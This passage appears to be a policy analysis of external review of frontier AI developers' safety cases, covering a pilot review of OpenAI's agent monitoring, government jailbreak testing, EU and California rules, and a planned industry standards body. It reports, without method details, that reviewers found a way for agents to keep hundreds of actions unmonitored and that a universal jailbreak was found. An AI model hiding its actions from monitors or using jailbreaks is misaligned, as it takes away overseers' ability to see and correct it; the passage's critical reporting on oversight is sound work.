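Even limited access can turn up serious flaws. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a trial review between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the reviewers found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

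As with tests of a model, a review that finds no flaw proves much less than one that does, because there may be a flaw in a part the reviewer couldn't examine. Limits on access therefore most weaken reviews meant to support a claim of safety, which is the use OpenAI has most reason to want. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to "confirm or provide additional evidence" for safety claims.

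Time is another limit. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, although it considered their judgement much worse than a human researcher's. The British AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

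Under the four assignments, each assessor looks at part of the evidence, and Transluce will see some of the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. As described so far, no assessor has the job of judging whether a complete case supports its top claim, even though small doubts about the parts can add up to a large doubt about the whole. No assessor has the job of judging whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, either. The reported terms also don't allow an assessor to stop a training run or a launch.

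An outside review of one of Anthropic's Risk Reports would come closer, because the reviewer could examine the whole argument. But Anthropic commits to such reviews only in narrow circumstances, and others happen only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust requests them. A critical review would embarrass the company but not oblige it to stop.

### What the law requires

Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. They write a safety framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model the rules cover. The report has to explain why the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Signatories also have to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

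This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring a safety case. The developer has to give a public authority its reasons for a conclusion about risk. But the Code doesn't require the developer to break its claim into sub-claims or list defeaters, so a few pages of loosely connected test results might pass for a justification if the AI Office didn't ask for more.

California's SB 53 requires neither a safety case nor outside evaluators. A large developer must publish and follow its safety framework and explain any important change to it. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessment and of any role outside evaluators played. It can meet these duties with a threshold framework.

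In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, groups Illinois's SB 315 with SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act and urges states to converge on the safeguards these measures share. He doesn't mention a duty to write a safety case in any of the state measures he lists, and neither the EU Code nor SB 53 requires one by name.

Two more California bills concern reviewers. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations that can assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet rules on independence. Both had passed the legislature by 9 September, when OpenAI endorsed them. OpenAI would prefer Congress to require independent assessments nationally, with common rules on assessors' qualifications and access. Such a law could set terms that assessors now have to negotiate with each company.

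### The planned standards body

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies have tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported later that month that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. They do not seem to have announced a launch by the end of November.

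Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the authority would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and would certify outside auditors. If it required minimum access for certified auditors, a developer could no longer offer each auditor different terms. It could also publish a standard for how developers assess confidence in a safety case, which Barrett and colleagues say the field lacks.

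The companies modelled the authority on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine firms and expel them, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but they went ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. They have not said what enforcement powers the authority would have. If it cannot penalise its founders, a company could launch a model even after the authority told it that its safety case was inadequate.
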